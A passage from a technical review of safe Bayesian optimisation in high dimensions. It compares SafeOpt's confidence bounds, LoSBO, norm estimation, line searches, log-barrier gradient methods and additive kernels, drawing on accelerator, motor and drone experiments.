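If β is set to 2, the certified distance in the same example is about 0.29 length-scales. In ten dimensions, the resulting ball has about 25 million times the volume of the one for β = 11.5. As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew in 2024, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants used a heuristic like this. They list published work with constants of 2, 3 and 4. In a September 2026 review, Stenger and colleagues found that most applications still use a constant, typically 2 or 3, and that these constants often invalidate the theoretical guarantee, though they may still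 produce usefully cautious behaviour.

A constant cannot be tuned safely by trial and error, because the failed attempts would be unsafe trials. Fiedler and colleagues therefore tested how often the constant 2 fails without adjustment to the problem. They generated 100 random functions of one parameter, each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set, and checked whether the whole function lay between the bounds. On average, part of the function lay outside the bounds in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. This number varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

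A bound that fails does no harm if the algorithm never samples there. The measurements in this test covered only a quarter of the range, so a bound could fail far from any data. The second experiment counted unsafe trials in runs of SafeOpt itself, with β = 2, a correct Lipschitz constant and a random safe starting point. On the worst of 100 functions, 2,862 of 10,000 runs included an unsafe trial. The average rate across all 100 was 3.95%.

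| Safety rule | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
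| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

Performance here is the recommended action's margin above the safety limit, as a percentage of the best possible margin. With valid bounds, SafeOpt never violated the safety limit, but nearly a third of its runs never got started, and doubling the norm bound raised that share to two-thirds. These functions had only one parameter, so SafeOpt can be severely cautious even in one dimension.

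Another option is to adjust β during the run. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes one such rule, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. The user chooses a risk tolerance α, the acceptable share of unsafe trials. Each violation raises a running total in proportion to 1 − α, each safe trial lowers it in proportion to α, and β increases with the total. With α = 0.05, 19 safe trials cancel one violation. The user doesn't have to guess a norm, but the rule controls an average rate and learns from violations, so it does not suit a problem where the first violation destroys the robot.

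### Bounds that a computer can evaluate

Fiedler and colleagues' first repair keeps the theorem and removes the worst-case information gain. Building on a 2013 thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori, they compute the multiplier from the actions that the algorithm has actually tried:

βₜ = B + (R/s)·√(2·info(A) + 2·ln(1/δ))

A is the list of tried actions, info(A) is the information defined in the previous section, and s² is the noise variance assumed by the model. With R = s = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 4.3 after 100 trials of the same action and 21.7 after 100 trials of almost uncorrelated actions. Safe exploration starts with trials clustered around the seed, so a multiplier based on the actual trials can stay well below the worst case.

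The multiplier, however, can never fall below B, the norm bound that the user still has to supply. The test functions have a norm of 10, so their multiplier is at least five times the usual constant of 2, which helps explain why so many valid runs never started. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that, as long as safety depends on a numerical norm bound, nobody can currently ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice.

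The second repair is LoSBO, whose safety rule needs only the Lipschitz bound L and the noise bound E. Its certified set is the seed plus a ball around each tried action, with radius (y − E − h)/L, where y is the measured value and h is the safety threshold. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose which certified action to try next. A wrong kernel or multiplier β can therefore waste trials but cannot cause a violation, so the user can tune both during the run. In the experiments, LoSBO with β = 2 outperformed SafeOpt run with the correct norm.

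A small practical drawback is that, close to the limit, noise can push a safe action's reading below h and trigger a needless emergency stop. To prevent these false alarms, the team set E to twice the true noise bound, which makes each ball slightly smaller. There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore everything within reach, and the team suspects that it can get stuck in unusual cases.

High dimensions also limit LoSBO's certified region. The region is made up of balls, each based on a single reading, so its volume cannot exceed the number of balls times the volume of the largest. With a radius of 0.5, certifying half of the ten-dimensional cube takes at least 201 balls, and half of the 20-dimensional cube takes more than 20 million.

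The original LoSBO also needs a grid, which Fiedler and colleagues consider impractical beyond about three dimensions. Their continuous variant, LoS-GP-UCB, searches inside each ball with a gradient-based optimiser and has the same safety guarantee. They simulated it on functions of two, six and ten parameters, with 100 trials per run. The ten-dimensional function was a single smooth hill, exp(−4‖x‖²), and each run started where its value was 0.4, at a distance of only 0.48 from the peak. The test shows the method can run in ten dimensions, but not that it can certify much of a ten-dimensional space. The team also found L by evaluating the known test functions on a fine grid, which is impossible for an unknown function.

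### Estimating the norm

Better prior knowledge could make valid bounds narrower. The test for any such method is what happens to safety when the prior is wrong.

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) proposed estimating the RKHS norm from data and treating it as a local quantity. This helps because functions are often most irregular in unsafe regions. A control system that multiplies its error by 0.9999 at each step settles, while one that multiplies it by 1.0001 eventually diverges. Performance therefore changes abruptly at the edge of stability, and a norm for the whole space has to account for that change even though a safe algorithm should never cross that edge.

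Tokmak and colleagues' 2025 algorithm ranks 1,000 random functions by norm and uses a value high in the ranking as its estimate of the true norm. In a test on a function with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt explored too cautiously to find the best action in the time available when the norm was guessed to be 25, and it made unsafe trials when the guess was 1. Tokmak's algorithm found the best action without any unsafe trials. In a separate test on 200 functions, it underestimated the norm only twice.

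Those 200 functions came from a random construction similar to the algorithm's own, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of function. If the true function is more irregular than the random ones, the estimated norm can be too low, and the safety proof no longer applies. This is harder to detect in high dimensions, because the measurements determine only a small part of each random function and the estimated norm depends mostly on how the user chose to generate the rest.

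The guarantee is also weaker than SafeOpt's. With the settings in these experiments, the guaranteed probability of a safe run is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and that figure holds only with 99% confidence over the random functions drawn.

### Sampling whole functions

The April 2026 method of Tokmak and colleagues, which they used on the Furuta pendulum, draws many functions from a distribution the user chooses and adjusts each one to fit the data. Its bounds at each action are the lowest and highest values of the adjusted functions.

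A larger grid requires more functions. The basic theorem requires 21,338 functions for 1,000 grid points, and taking the extremes of so many makes the bounds wide. In the example, only 41 of the functions touched the bounds. A refined version of the theorem uses such a count to justify a smaller sample, and needed 674 functions for its final bounds. The pendulum had two parameters and 10,201 grid points, or 101 per axis. Ten parameters at that resolution would need about 10²⁰ points, and Tokmak and colleagues leave scaling to future work.

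They also don't show how the method behaves when the distribution is wrong. If the true function has a sharp drop that the distribution almost never produces, the bounds will probably miss it, and drawing more functions from the same distribution is unlikely to help. Even with a correct distribution, the guarantee applies to each trial separately. The experiments allowed a 10% chance of failure per trial. If failures were independent, a method that failed at exactly this rate would have an 88% chance of at least one violation in 20 trials. There were no violations in the 20 pendulum trials, so on this one system the method did better than its theorem requires.

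### Longer length-scales

The most successful recent idea in ordinary high-dimensional optimisation is to assume that actions further apart are still related. The typical distance between random points in a d-dimensional unit cube grows with √d. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) finds that, with a fixed length-scale of 0.5, a model in 24 dimensions treats even 5,000 points as almost independent. The paper therefore proposes a prior that makes the length-scale grow with √d too.

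For a squared-exponential kernel with a length-scale of 0.5, two points at a typical distance have a correlation of about 0.5 in two dimensions and 0.0003 in 24. Increasing the length-scale in proportion to √d, where d is the number of dimensions, brings it to 1.73 in 24 dimensions and restores the correlation to about 0.5. Information gain then rises more slowly, and standard methods worked well on problems with up to thousands of parameters. *Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024) obtained a similar improvement without a prior on the length-scale, by starting the fit from a larger value. *BO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark, describes the √d prior as arguably the simplest solution so far.

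For safe exploration, the same change loosens the safety check. Suppose f must stay at or above 0, a measurement shows that f = 1 at some action, and the algorithm is evaluating an untried action 0.5 away with β = 2. With a length-scale of 1.73, the lower bound on f at the untried action is 0.39, so the algorithm certifies it. If the correct length-scale is 0.5, the lower bound should have been −0.98, and given the measurement, there is about a 22% chance that f is below 0 there.

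Assuming too long a length-scale wastes a trial in ordinary optimisation but may break the robot in safe exploration. Raising the norm bound B does not always repair the error, because a function that varies over short distances may not belong to the RKHS of a kernel with a longer length-scale. Fiedler and colleagues tested a length-scale four times too long in their one-dimensional problems, and SafeOpt made unsafe trials even with the correct norm. LoSBO stayed safe because its rule does not use the length-scale.

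The algorithm also cannot rely on early data to correct the prior. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) fitted a model to ten observations of a 1,000-dimensional function whose true length-scale was 0.5. The fitted length-scale fell between the true value and the one the prior favoured. A safe-exploration algorithm has to make its first decisions with about that much data.

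The √d rule assumes that functions become smoother as parameters are added. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) makes this explicit, and adds that growth faster than √d would amount to assuming that f is constant. The assumption may be justified for some problems, for instance if each added parameter has only a small effect. But good optimisation results do not show that the assumption holds, because an optimiser can do well with a model that is wrong in places.

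*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports the trade-off in a simulation of tuning an antenna's tilt and beam width. Changing the length-scale widened the certified region and increased exploration but also raised the risk of unsafe trials.

For ordinary high-dimensional problems, Stenger and colleagues recommend priors that favour long length-scales, but the safe-exploration studies in their review mostly use short ones, fixed before the first trial. They examined 110 hardware studies, of which 16 used safe exploration. The vast majority of the 110 tuned fewer than ten parameters. They list choosing the multiplier and kernel settings before a run, in an application beyond laboratory demonstrations, as an open problem.

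## What is gained by searching along lines or only nearby?

SafeOpt tries to certify and search everything it can reach from the safe seed, and the work this takes grows exponentially with dimension. Two families of methods search less of the space. One runs SafeOpt along a single line at a time, and the other takes small steps from the current action without ever modeling the rest of the space. Both can handle dozens of parameters or more with a proof of safety, but under a safety limit neither is guaranteed to find the best reachable action.

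### One line at a time

Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, introduced LineBO, which works as follows.

1. Start from a known action, which has to be safe if there is a safety limit.
2. Pick a direction: at random, along one parameter's axis, or along an estimate of the steepest improvement.
3. Run Bayesian optimisation on the line through the current best action in that direction, until the best point on the line is clear to within ε.
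4. Move to that point and go back to step 2.

The safe version, SafeLineBO, uses SafeOpt in step 3. SafeOpt requires a grid, which is practical here because a line takes only a few hundred points. The certified set on a line is an interval, so only its two ends can be expanders.

Each search along a line has dimension d = 1. A Matérn kernel keeps its smoothness ν on a line, so even the drone's kernel meets the StageOpt bound's condition d < 2ν, which it fails with three parameters.

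All measurements go into one Gaussian process over the full space, so data from earlier lines help on later ones. But sharing data also raises the confidence multiplier. Suppose 100 lines each yield 5 nats of information, with B = R = 1 and δ = 0.01 for the whole run. With a separate model for each line, and a failure probability of δ/100 per line, the standard formula gives a multiplier of 6.5. A shared model could accumulate up to 500 nats, which would raise the multiplier to as high as 32.8. The extra data would, however, reduce the uncertainty that it multiplies. Kirschner and colleagues note that separate models keep the theoretical guarantees, as long as the search solves each line accurately enough.

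### Effective dimension and the two rates

Many functions of 40 parameters vary in far fewer than 40 independent directions. The effective dimension dₑ of a function is the number of independent directions in which it varies. Formally, dₑ is the dimension of the smallest linear subspace for which moving at right angles to the subspace never changes the function. If a laser's energy depends on 40 settings only through the sum of the first 20 and the sum of the last 20, the energy has an effective dimension of 2.

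Without a safety limit, and with random directions, the gap between LineBO's result and the best possible value after K lines is at most of the order of

(ln(1/δ) / K)^(2/(dₑ − 1)) + ε

The exponent comes from the chance that a random line passes near the optimum. A twice-differentiable function is nearly flat around its optimum, so the actions whose values are within τ of the best include a ball with a radius proportional to √τ. A random line hits a ball of radius r with probability proportional to r^(dₑ − 1), so hitting this one takes about (1/τ)^((dₑ − 1)/2) lines. For τ = 0.01, and with constants set to one, it takes 10 lines for dₑ = 2, 10,000 for dₑ = 5 and a billion for dₑ = 10.

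The full dimension d does not appear in this rate, and the user does not need to know dₑ in advance. But the number of lines still grows exponentially with dₑ, so LineBO helps with a high-dimensional problem only if dₑ is small or a local optimum is good enough.

For the local case, Kirschner and colleagues assume that the search starts and stays in a region where the function is shaped like a bowl. A random direction captures on average 1/d of the squared slope. If q is the ratio of the bowl's greatest curvature to its least, each line shrinks the expected gap by a factor of

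1 − 1/(q·d)

apart from an error that depends on how accurately the algorithm solves each line. With d = 40 and q = 10, each line removes one part in 400, and reducing the gap tenfold takes about 920 lines. For the squared-exponential kernel, the gap after T trials is at most of the order of d^(3/2)·√(ln T / T). Ignoring the logarithm, the number of trials grows with d³, so ten times as many parameters need a thousand times as many trials. That is expensive, but it is polynomial.

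### Where a safe line search gets stuck

SafeOpt's proof covers every line that SafeLineBO searches, so the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ if the failure probabilities for the lines add up to no more than δ. The global rate does not apply, because it assumes that the algorithm can search each line from end to end. SafeOpt can search only the part of the line that it can certify outwards from the current action, so it cannot reach an optimum beyond an unsafe gap, even if the line passes through that optimum.

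A U-shaped safe set shows how this can stop the search permanently. The left arm covers x from 0 to 1 and the right arm covers x from 4 to 5, both from y = 0 to y = 3. A floor with y between 0 and 1 joins them. The best action is at (4.5, 3), at the top of the right arm, and performance falls with distance from it. SafeLineBO starts at (0.5, 3), at the top of the left arm. A horizontal line takes it to (1, 3), 3.5 away from the best action. Every safe line from there leads back into the left arm or straight down its edge, where all points are farther from the best action. SafeLineBO therefore stays at (1, 3) however many directions it tries.

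SafeOpt, searching in two dimensions, could extend its certified set down the left arm, along the floor and up the right arm, because it measures actions that enlarge the set even when they perform badly. Kirschner and colleagues acknowledge such counterexamples but expect them to matter little in practice, especially if the optimum is well away from the safety limit.

A convex safe set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, rules out this trap but not the one described in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022). When the best action lies on the safety boundary, a line search can arrive at the wrong point on that boundary. From there, only a narrow range of directions is both safe and an improvement, and finding one by chance gets harder as the dimension grows.

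### Tuning two particle accelerators

The Swiss Free Electron Laser (SwissFEL) accelerates electrons to produce very short X-ray pulses, and its operators regularly retune it to raise the pulse energy. In the 2019 experiments, Kirschner and colleagues tuned between 5 and 40 parameters chosen by experts on the machine. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the search had found a setting with a higher pulse energy than the operators' previous one.

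The safety limit was a minimum pulse energy, which matters while other scientists are using the beam. Electron losses can damage the equipment, but for technical reasons the team could not use the loss monitors at the time, so a violation would have meant a weak beam rather than a damaged machine. The search was also trying to increase pulse energy, so every improvement moved the laser further from the limit. That is the easiest case for a safe line search, and the team's simulated benchmarks had the same feature.

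SafeLineBO kept the pulse energy above the limit, but limited machine time allowed only a few runs. Two runs of LineBO and two of Nelder–Mead, a standard search method that uses no statistical model, all started from the same deliberately poor setting. The team reports one run with 40 parameters.

The proof also has a gap in this setting. On SwissFEL, the algorithm chose each direction by estimating the slope from about 2d small trial steps around the current action. These steps lie off the line that SafeOpt searches, and the published procedure does not check them for safety.

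Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, closed this gap by also choosing the direction-finding trials from the certified set. They also limited each step to 10% of the allowed range. With their settings, a search over 16 parameters uses 32 trials to choose a direction and then 10 to search along the line.

They tested the new version at the High-Intensity Proton Accelerator in Switzerland, where a protection system stops the beam if losses get too high. In a low-intensity test with five magnets, Nelder–Mead triggered a stop at step 12 and LineBO without its safety rule at step 19, while the safe versions triggered none.

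Kirschner and colleagues tuned 16 magnets at full intensity, subject to limits on 224 signals. The version that estimated the best direction finished twice without stopping the beam, but a version that changed one magnet at a time triggered a stop. The protection system stops the beam to prevent damage, but restarting takes a long time. The team had left no extra margin below the limit and had merged the 224 signals into one by taking their maximum. A maximum of smooth functions can have sharp corners, which a smooth kernel does not allow for. They suspect that either this mismatch or noise close to the limit caused the stop, and they recommend a larger margin and shorter length-scales.

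The loss monitors at SwissFEL were working by then, and the team used 16 of them as the safety constraint in another experiment. The monitors recorded no losses, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the algorithm behaves near the safety limit.

### Staying behind a barrier

LB-SGD, the algorithm that Usmanova and colleagues propose, does without a Gaussian process. Its name is short for log-barrier stochastic gradient descent, which means that it repeatedly steps down an estimated slope. Let c(x) be the cost to minimise, and let a(x) = f(x) − h be the margin between the safety function and its limit. LB-SGD minimises

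B(x) = c(x) − η · ln a(x)

where η is a small positive number. If there are several limits, each adds its own logarithm.

The logarithm acts as a barrier because its slope grows as the margin shrinks. It adds η/a times the slope of the margin to each step. For η = 0.01, that factor is 0.02 at a margin of 0.5, 1 at a margin of 0.01, and 10 at a margin of 0.001. Close to the limit, the barrier outweighs the cost and moves the search away from it. For example, if the cost is −x and the margin is 1 − x, the lowest point of B is at x = 0.99, just inside the limit.

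A barrier alone is not enough, because a long step could jump over it. LB-SGD therefore limits the length s of each step to

s ≤ a / (2|θ| + √(a·M))

Here θ is the slope of the safety function in the direction of the step, and M is the fastest rate at which that slope can change. Over a step of length s, the margin can fall by at most |θ|s + Ms²/2, and the formula keeps that drop below half the current margin. With a = 0.5, θ = 1 and M = 2, the longest allowed step is 0.167, and the margin can fall by at most 0.194.

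Since every step leaves at least half the margin, no step crosses the limit. Noise makes a and θ uncertain, so LB-SGD uses a lower confidence bound for a and an upper one for |θ|. Adding up the small failure probabilities of all steps bounds the chance of a failure during the whole run. When LB-SGD can measure only values, it estimates slopes by comparing the current action with random points very close to it. A similar limit on distance keeps those points safe.

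Repeatedly halving the margin would shrink the steps toward zero, so the convergence proof must also show that the barrier moves the search away from the boundary before the steps become too small. This requires that, at every point near the boundary, some direction leads away from all nearby limits at once. The guaranteed distance from the boundary is η times a constant that falls quickly as the number of limits grows. In the most favourable case, the constant is about 0.04 for one limit and 3 × 10⁻²⁰ for ten. The published rates treat this constant as fixed, so they don't show the potentially severe effect of having many limits.

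LB-SGD needs a safe starting action with a known margin and upper bounds on how fast the functions and their slopes can change, but it does not need a kernel or a norm bound. Usmanova and colleagues argue that M, the bound for the slopes, is often easier to estimate than the Lipschitz constant, the bound for the functions, but the safety proof still depends on a number the user has to supply.

### The cost at ten, a thousand and a billion parameters

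With only value measurements, LB-SGD needs on the order of d²/ε⁷ trials for non-convex functions and d²/ε⁶ for convex ones. Shamir proved in 2013 that no method can solve all convex problems with constraints known in advance in fewer than about d²/ε² trials. The table uses ε = 0.1 and sets all constants to one.

| Parameters | LB-SGD, not convex | LB-SGD, convex | Lower bound, convex with known constraints |
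|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁹ | 10⁸ | 10⁴ |
| 1,000 | 10¹³ | 10¹² | 10⁸ |
| 1 billion | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁰ |

The dependence on dimension is the same in every column. In the convex case, LB-SGD's bound is 10,000 times the lower bound whether there are ten parameters or a billion. Not all of that gap is due to safety, because the best practical method for known constraints already needs about d²/ε³ trials. Usmanova and colleagues compare LB-SGD with that method and attribute a factor of 1/ε³, or 1,000 here, to not knowing the safety limits. They knew of no lower bound for convex problems with unknown limits, so a better algorithm might reduce that factor.

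The gain over global search depends on the number of parameters, d. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, the lower bound that Scarlett and colleagues proved for finding the global optimum is about 5 × 10⁸ trials at d = 10, close to LB-SGD's figure. At d = 1,000 it is about 10⁶⁶⁹ trials, compared with 10¹³ for LB-SGD. The two bounds measure success differently, so only the huge difference at d = 1,000 is meaningful.

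Searching a billion parameters is still impractical. At a million trials per second, the 10²⁵ trials needed would take about 300 billion years. Even the number of trials in the lower bound, which involves no unknown limits, would take three million years. The factor d² comes from estimating slopes from noisy values. If each trial also returned an unbiased estimate of the slopes, LB-SGD would need about 1/ε⁷ trials, or 10 million, in any dimension, provided the hidden constants did not grow with the dimension.

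### How LB-SGD performed

Usmanova and colleagues compared LB-SGD with safe LineBO on a smooth hill in 2, 10 and 20 dimensions, averaging over ten runs. When the best safe action was on the boundary, LineBO had difficulty reaching it, while LB-SGD made steady progress. When the boundary was far away, LineBO no longer had this difficulty and could be very efficient. In 20 dimensions, LB-SGD took 2.7 seconds of computing time and LineBO took 1,038 seconds for the same number of trials.

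These tests used far fewer measurements than the theorem requires. In 20 dimensions, LB-SGD took about ten measurements per step. With constants set to one and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires d²/ε⁴, or four million. The method can therefore work well with little data, at least on smooth test functions, but the runs do not test the guarantee.

A larger test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. The robot's policy was a neural network with about 588,400 parameters. The formula for value measurements gives around 3 × 10¹⁸ trials for a policy of that size. The experiment was feasible because the team instead obtained slopes from a learned model of the robot's environment.

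Each policy was first trained on an easier task with a larger goal area, so that it would be safe at the start of the harder task. LB-SGD then kept the average safety cost within its limit on the harder task for all three types of robot, with five random seeds each. The augmented Lagrangian method, a common alternative that adjusts a penalty for violations during training, exceeded the limit soon after the switch to the harder task. LB-SGD ended with slightly lower performance because it explored less.

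The proof does not cover this result. The learned model gives biased slopes, and the team states that the theorem's assumptions about measurement and noise do not hold. The limit applied to the expected cost of an episode, so individual collisions could still happen. The safe start also depended on earlier training that had no safety guarantee.

### What local search gives up

Without convexity, LB-SGD is only guaranteed to reach a point where no small safe step noticeably improves performance. Suppose performance has a peak of 1 near the start and a peak of 3 farther away, with a poor but safe stretch between them. LB-SGD stops at the first peak, but SafeOpt can cross the stretch because it explores actions that might lead somewhere better.

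Local search also misses safe regions that have no safe connection to the start, but so does SafeOpt. In the U-shaped example, however, a line search misses the best action even though that action is connected to the start.

How much this matters depends on the problem. On the two accelerators, limiting step size did not worsen the final result, and Kirschner and colleagues concluded that good local solutions were available there. Experts could choose sensible ranges and a reasonable starting point for these machines. A local search from a poor starting point lacks this advantage, but the user can repeat it from other points known to be safe.

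### Newer local methods

LB-SGD needs many measurements near the boundary because it divides by a noisy margin. If the true margin is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.005 too low, the barrier's push is twice as strong as it should be. SafePD, the method in *Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint* (Usmanova and Levy, 2025), avoids the division by minimising c(x) − λ·a(x), where λ sets the weight on safety. In the convex case, it starts with λ large enough to keep the minimiser safe. It then lowers λ in steps small enough that the next minimiser lies inside a ball around the current action that the Lipschitz constant certifies as safe. For non-convex problems, SafePD solves a series of convex approximations.

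The table compares the number of trials when each trial returns noisy slopes as well as values. It omits constants and logarithms.

| Type of problem | LB-SGD | SafePD, one limit | SafePD, several limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex (bowl-shaped) | 1/ε⁵ | 1/ε² | 1/ε³ |
| Convex | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁵ |
| Not convex | 1/ε⁷ | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁷ |

For a convex problem with one limit and ε = 0.1, SafePD's bound is a hundred times smaller, so a large part of the earlier bound that seemed due to safety came from the barrier. The advantage disappears for non-convex problems with several limits, where SafePD has to merge the limits into a single smooth function. In Usmanova and Levy's main simulation, SafePD did clearly better at the higher of two noise levels, but the simulation had only two parameters, and they describe the experiments as illustrative.

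Other recent work handles unknown constraints without claiming the same kind of safety. *Zeroth-Order Constrained Optimization from a Control Perspective via Feedback Linearization* (2025) applies ideas from control theory to nonconvex problems whose constraints the algorithm can only measure. *Random-Subspace Sequential Quadratic Programming for Constrained Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) searches a random subspace at each step. The subspace's size depends mainly on the number of constraints and only logarithmically on the number of parameters. Its theorem shows that the search converges to the safe region, but doesn't guarantee that every trial along the way is safe.

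*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the log barrier to training language models on human judgments. It guarantees that every policy run during training, including the slightly altered copies the algorithm uses to estimate slopes, meets limits on average harmlessness, provided training starts from a policy that already meets them. People compare pairs of responses and judge whether single responses are acceptable. The algorithm converts the share of positive answers into an estimate of the margin and uses a lower bound on that margin in the barrier.

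The bound is on the order of 1/ε⁶ + d³/ε⁵ sampled conversations and 1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷ human judgments, where d is the number of policy parameters. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the leading terms as ε approaches zero do not depend on d. However, the d³ term is smaller than 1/ε⁶ only when ε is below 1/d³, which is 0.001 for ten parameters and 10⁻²⁷ for a billion. At ε = 0.1 and with constants set to one, the bound for a policy with only 1,000 parameters is about 10¹⁴ conversations and 10²² judgments.

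In experiments on a small synthetic problem and a language-model task, the method stayed within its limits throughout training. A standard method without the barrier crossed the limits repeatedly but came closer to the best achievable reward. Nobody could collect the 10²² judgments that the proof requires at realistic model sizes, so the method's safety at that scale depends on it needing far less data.

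## Does splitting the problem into small parts help?

Line searches and small steps save trials by exploring less of the space. Additive models save them by assuming more about the safety function, namely that it is a sum of functions of only a few variables each:

f(x) = f₁(x⁽¹⁾) + f₂(x⁽²⁾) + … + f_M(x⁽ᴹ⁾)

Here x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽ᴹ⁾ are groups of variables. *High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation and Bandits via Additive Models* (Kandasamy, Schneider and Póczos, 2015) applied this assumption to ordinary Bayesian optimisation, with groups that do not overlap. The kernel is then also a sum, with one term per group.

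The assumption lets an algorithm predict the results of actions far from any it has tried. If f(x₁, x₂) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), then f(1, 1) must equal f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0). Trials that change one variable at a time therefore determine what happens when both change.

### Why a sum is cheaper to learn

In 2011, Krause and Ong, in *Contextual Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, bounded the information gain of a sum of two kernels:

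γₜ(k₁ + k₂) ≤ γₜ(k₁) + γₜ(k₂) + 2·ln t

Applying this repeatedly to M groups of equal size bounds the information gain by M·γₜ(one group) + 2(M − 1)·ln t. The size of the largest group determines how fast the information gain rises with t, while the number of groups only multiplies that gain.

If 20 variables are split into ten pairs, with a squared-exponential kernel for each pair, the information gain after t trials is at most about 10·(ln t)³ + 18·ln t. The bound for a single function of all 20 variables is about (ln t)²¹. After a million trials, with omitted constants set to one, the two bounds are about 27,000 and 10²⁴ nats. The second is useless because a million measurements with a noise variance of 0.01 can provide at most 2.3 million nats.

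For Matérn kernels, the condition d < 2ν now applies to the size of a group. The drone's kernel fails this condition with three parameters but meets it with 20 parameters split into ten pairs. The StageOpt bound on the number of trials is then finite but still large, because γ² is about a hundred times larger with ten groups than with one. The confidence multiplier β also rises more slowly, so the certified set is less conservative.

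The bound that Kandasamy and colleagues proved for squared-exponential kernels also grows only linearly with the total number of variables. It contains a factor of dᵈ, where d is the group size, so the factor is 4 for pairs and 3,125 for groups of five. Kandasamy and colleagues have acknowledged an error in their analysis of how well their algorithm optimises, but Krause and Ong's inequality does not depend on that analysis.

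### SafeCtrlBO on an electric motor

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) combined additive kernels with safe exploration in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, and say they were the first to do so. They designed their algorithm, SafeCtrlBO, for machines with several controllers and roughly 6 to 20 parameters. LineBO often needs hundreds of trials, which is too many for such machines because each trial can take minutes and causes wear.

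SafeCtrlBO doesn't require the user to name any groups. It starts with a one-dimensional squared-exponential kernel zᵢ for each variable and builds a kernel for every order of interaction:

- order 1 adds the single kernels, z₁ + z₂ + …
- order 2 adds the products of all pairs, z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + …
- order D, where D is the number of variables, is the product of all of them.

The algorithm uses the sum of all the orders, which has 63 products for six variables and more than a million for 20. This sum can represent any interaction, but it loses the improved rate. One of its terms, the product of all the zᵢ, is the ordinary squared-exponential kernel in D dimensions, and adding other kernels to it cannot reduce the information gain. The extra low-order terms may still help the model predict well from little data.

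The theorem for SafeCtrlBO's expansion stage reflects this. The number of trials it requires is

t ≥ C · (β√d / ε)ᵈ

where C is a constant that depends on the problem. With six parameters, β = 2, ε = 0.1 and C = 1, this is about 14 billion trials.

SafeCtrlBO also simplifies SafeOpt's search for expanders, which reduces the computing needed to choose each trial. It measures the most uncertain action on the boundary of the certified set, where a lower bound equals its limit, instead of checking what each candidate might certify. Wang and colleagues prove that this picks the same action as a search of the whole outer part of the certified set if that part is "sufficiently large", but they give no figure. A poor choice would only waste a trial, because every boundary action is already certified.

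The SafeCtrlBO experiment tuned six parameters on a permanent-magnet synchronous motor, two gains for each of three controllers. SafeCtrlBO found good gains more efficiently than existing safe algorithms, which supports using additive kernels to reduce the number of trials. A test on one motor cannot show that a guarantee of safety over the whole run holds.

### Choosing which interactions to keep

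Summing over all orders takes a lot of computing, so Zheng, Wang and colleagues' follow-up paper, *Robotic Control Optimization Through Kernel Selection in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), kept only the orders that best fitted a set of initial measurements. They tested this in Safe Control Gym, a set of simulated control tasks, by tuning nine gains of a drone that flies a figure of eight in a vertical plane.

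Kernels of orders 2, 3 and 4 had the lowest fitting errors. With these three, the search raised the drone's tracking reward by 42.75% and levelled off after about 80 iterations, at a performance score of 81. LineBO reached 69 in 200 iterations. A standard choice of kernels, order 1 plus order 9, never got above 80.

However, the fitting errors were close, with order 8 only about 5% worse than order 2, and the ranking rested on 36 measured settings. Zheng and colleagues chose these settings by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads points evenly over the full range of every gain, and they describe no step that restricts the points to safe gains. They also report that the search avoided unsafe settings after 20 iterations, which is weaker than avoiding them from the first trial. An early crash does no harm in a simulator, but on a real drone the 36 initial flights would happen before any certificate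 existed.

### Two safe changes that are unsafe together

If the model leaves out an interaction that matters, its confidence bounds are wrong. Suppose a machine has two gains between 0 and 1, the limit is 0, and the true safety function is

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − 0.3x₁ − 0.3x₂ − 0.6x₁x₂

The safe seed (0, 0) has a value of 1. Raising either gain alone to 1 lowers the value to 0.7, which is still safe, but raising both to 1 lowers it to −0.2, which is unsafe.

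An algorithm with a purely additive model tries the seed and each single change. The model then predicts 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 for the combination. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the uncertainty of that prediction is at most 0.09. With β = 2, the lower bound is about 0.23, so the algorithm certifies the unsafe combination.

An ordinary squared-exponential kernel with a length-scale of 1 avoids this mistake. It predicts 0.48 from the same three values, but with an uncertainty of 0.63, so the lower bound is −0.78. The additive model needs fewer trials because it has almost no uncertainty about combinations, which is also why it wrongly certifies this one.

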